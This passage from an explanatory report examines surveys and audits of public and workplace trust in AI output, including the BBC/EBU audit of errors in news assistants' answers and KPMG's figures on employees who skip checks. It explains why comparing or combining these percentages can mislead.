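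The systems also found more than ten genuine mistakes that people had made in the original briefs without using AI. Researchers would therefore need to compare new filings with older ones before blaming AI for every faulty citation.

### Public trust in AI news summaries

Unlike court records, surveys ask people directly what they believe. In the BBC's 2025 survey *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. At the same time, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, released an audit called *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of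 the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

The survey and the audit together do not prove that people trust these programs too much, because the survey percentage is a share of people and the audit percentages are shares of answers. Subtracting one from the other even gives the opposite result. If 35% of adults trust AI summaries and 55% of the answers had no significant problem, the difference is −20 points, which would mean that the public underestimates AI.

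To calculate the actual gap, researchers would need to know how accurate each person thinks the answers are, including people who did not say they trusted them. The table shows the gap under two of the audit's standards if the third who trust AI think 95% of its answers are right, with two guesses for what everyone else thinks.

| What the other two thirds believe | Average belief | Gap if 80% of answers are right (no major inaccuracy) | Gap if 55% are right (no significant problem) |
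|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of answers are right | 78% | −2 points | +23 points |
| 30% of answers are right | 52% | −28 points | −3 points |

The same published figures are compatible with a large overestimate, a large underestimate or almost no gap. The choice of standard alone changes the result by 25 points, and it is unclear which standard the public used. The journalists counted bad sourcing as a significant problem, but someone who trusts a summary to be accurate may not care whether it links to the right article.

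The survey and the audit also covered different things. British adults gave a general opinion of AI summaries, and some may have been thinking of a program they use for recipes or emails. The journalists judged four assistants on questions about the news. Some respondents told Ryser and colleagues that their trust varied a great deal between such uses, so a single answer about trusting AI can be misleading.

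### Employees who do not check

Workplace surveys often ask whether people check AI output rather than whether they trust it. Ryser and colleagues cite a much-quoted figure of 66% from a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. They describe it in one place as the share of employees who *rely* on AI output without verifying its accuracy and in another as the share who *trust* it without checking, but people may rely on an answer they doubt. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by EY, another accounting firm, in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked what AI gave them (27% in Germany).

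The 66% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often these employees skip a check. An employee who never checks anything and one who left a single email unchecked could both say they have relied on AI output without verifying it. Some work also needs no separate check. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents used ChatGPT only to shorten or rearrange their own writing and dropped the result if they didn't like it. They already knew what the text was supposed to say, so they could judge the result by reading it.

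More than half of the employees in the KPMG study also reported making mistakes at work because they had relied too much on AI. This is better evidence of harm, but like the court cases, it doesn't include the number of times people used AI. An employee who made one mistake in a thousand uses counts the same as one who made a hundred. Employees can also report only the mistakes they know about.

Multiplying the survey figures to estimate how much AI-assisted work contains an unchecked error is no sounder than subtracting them. If 66% of employees do not check and 45% of answers have a significant problem, the product is 30%. Using that product as the estimate treats a share of employees as a share of answers and applies an error rate for news questions to office work. It also assumes that people are no more likely to check a doubtful answer than a sound one.
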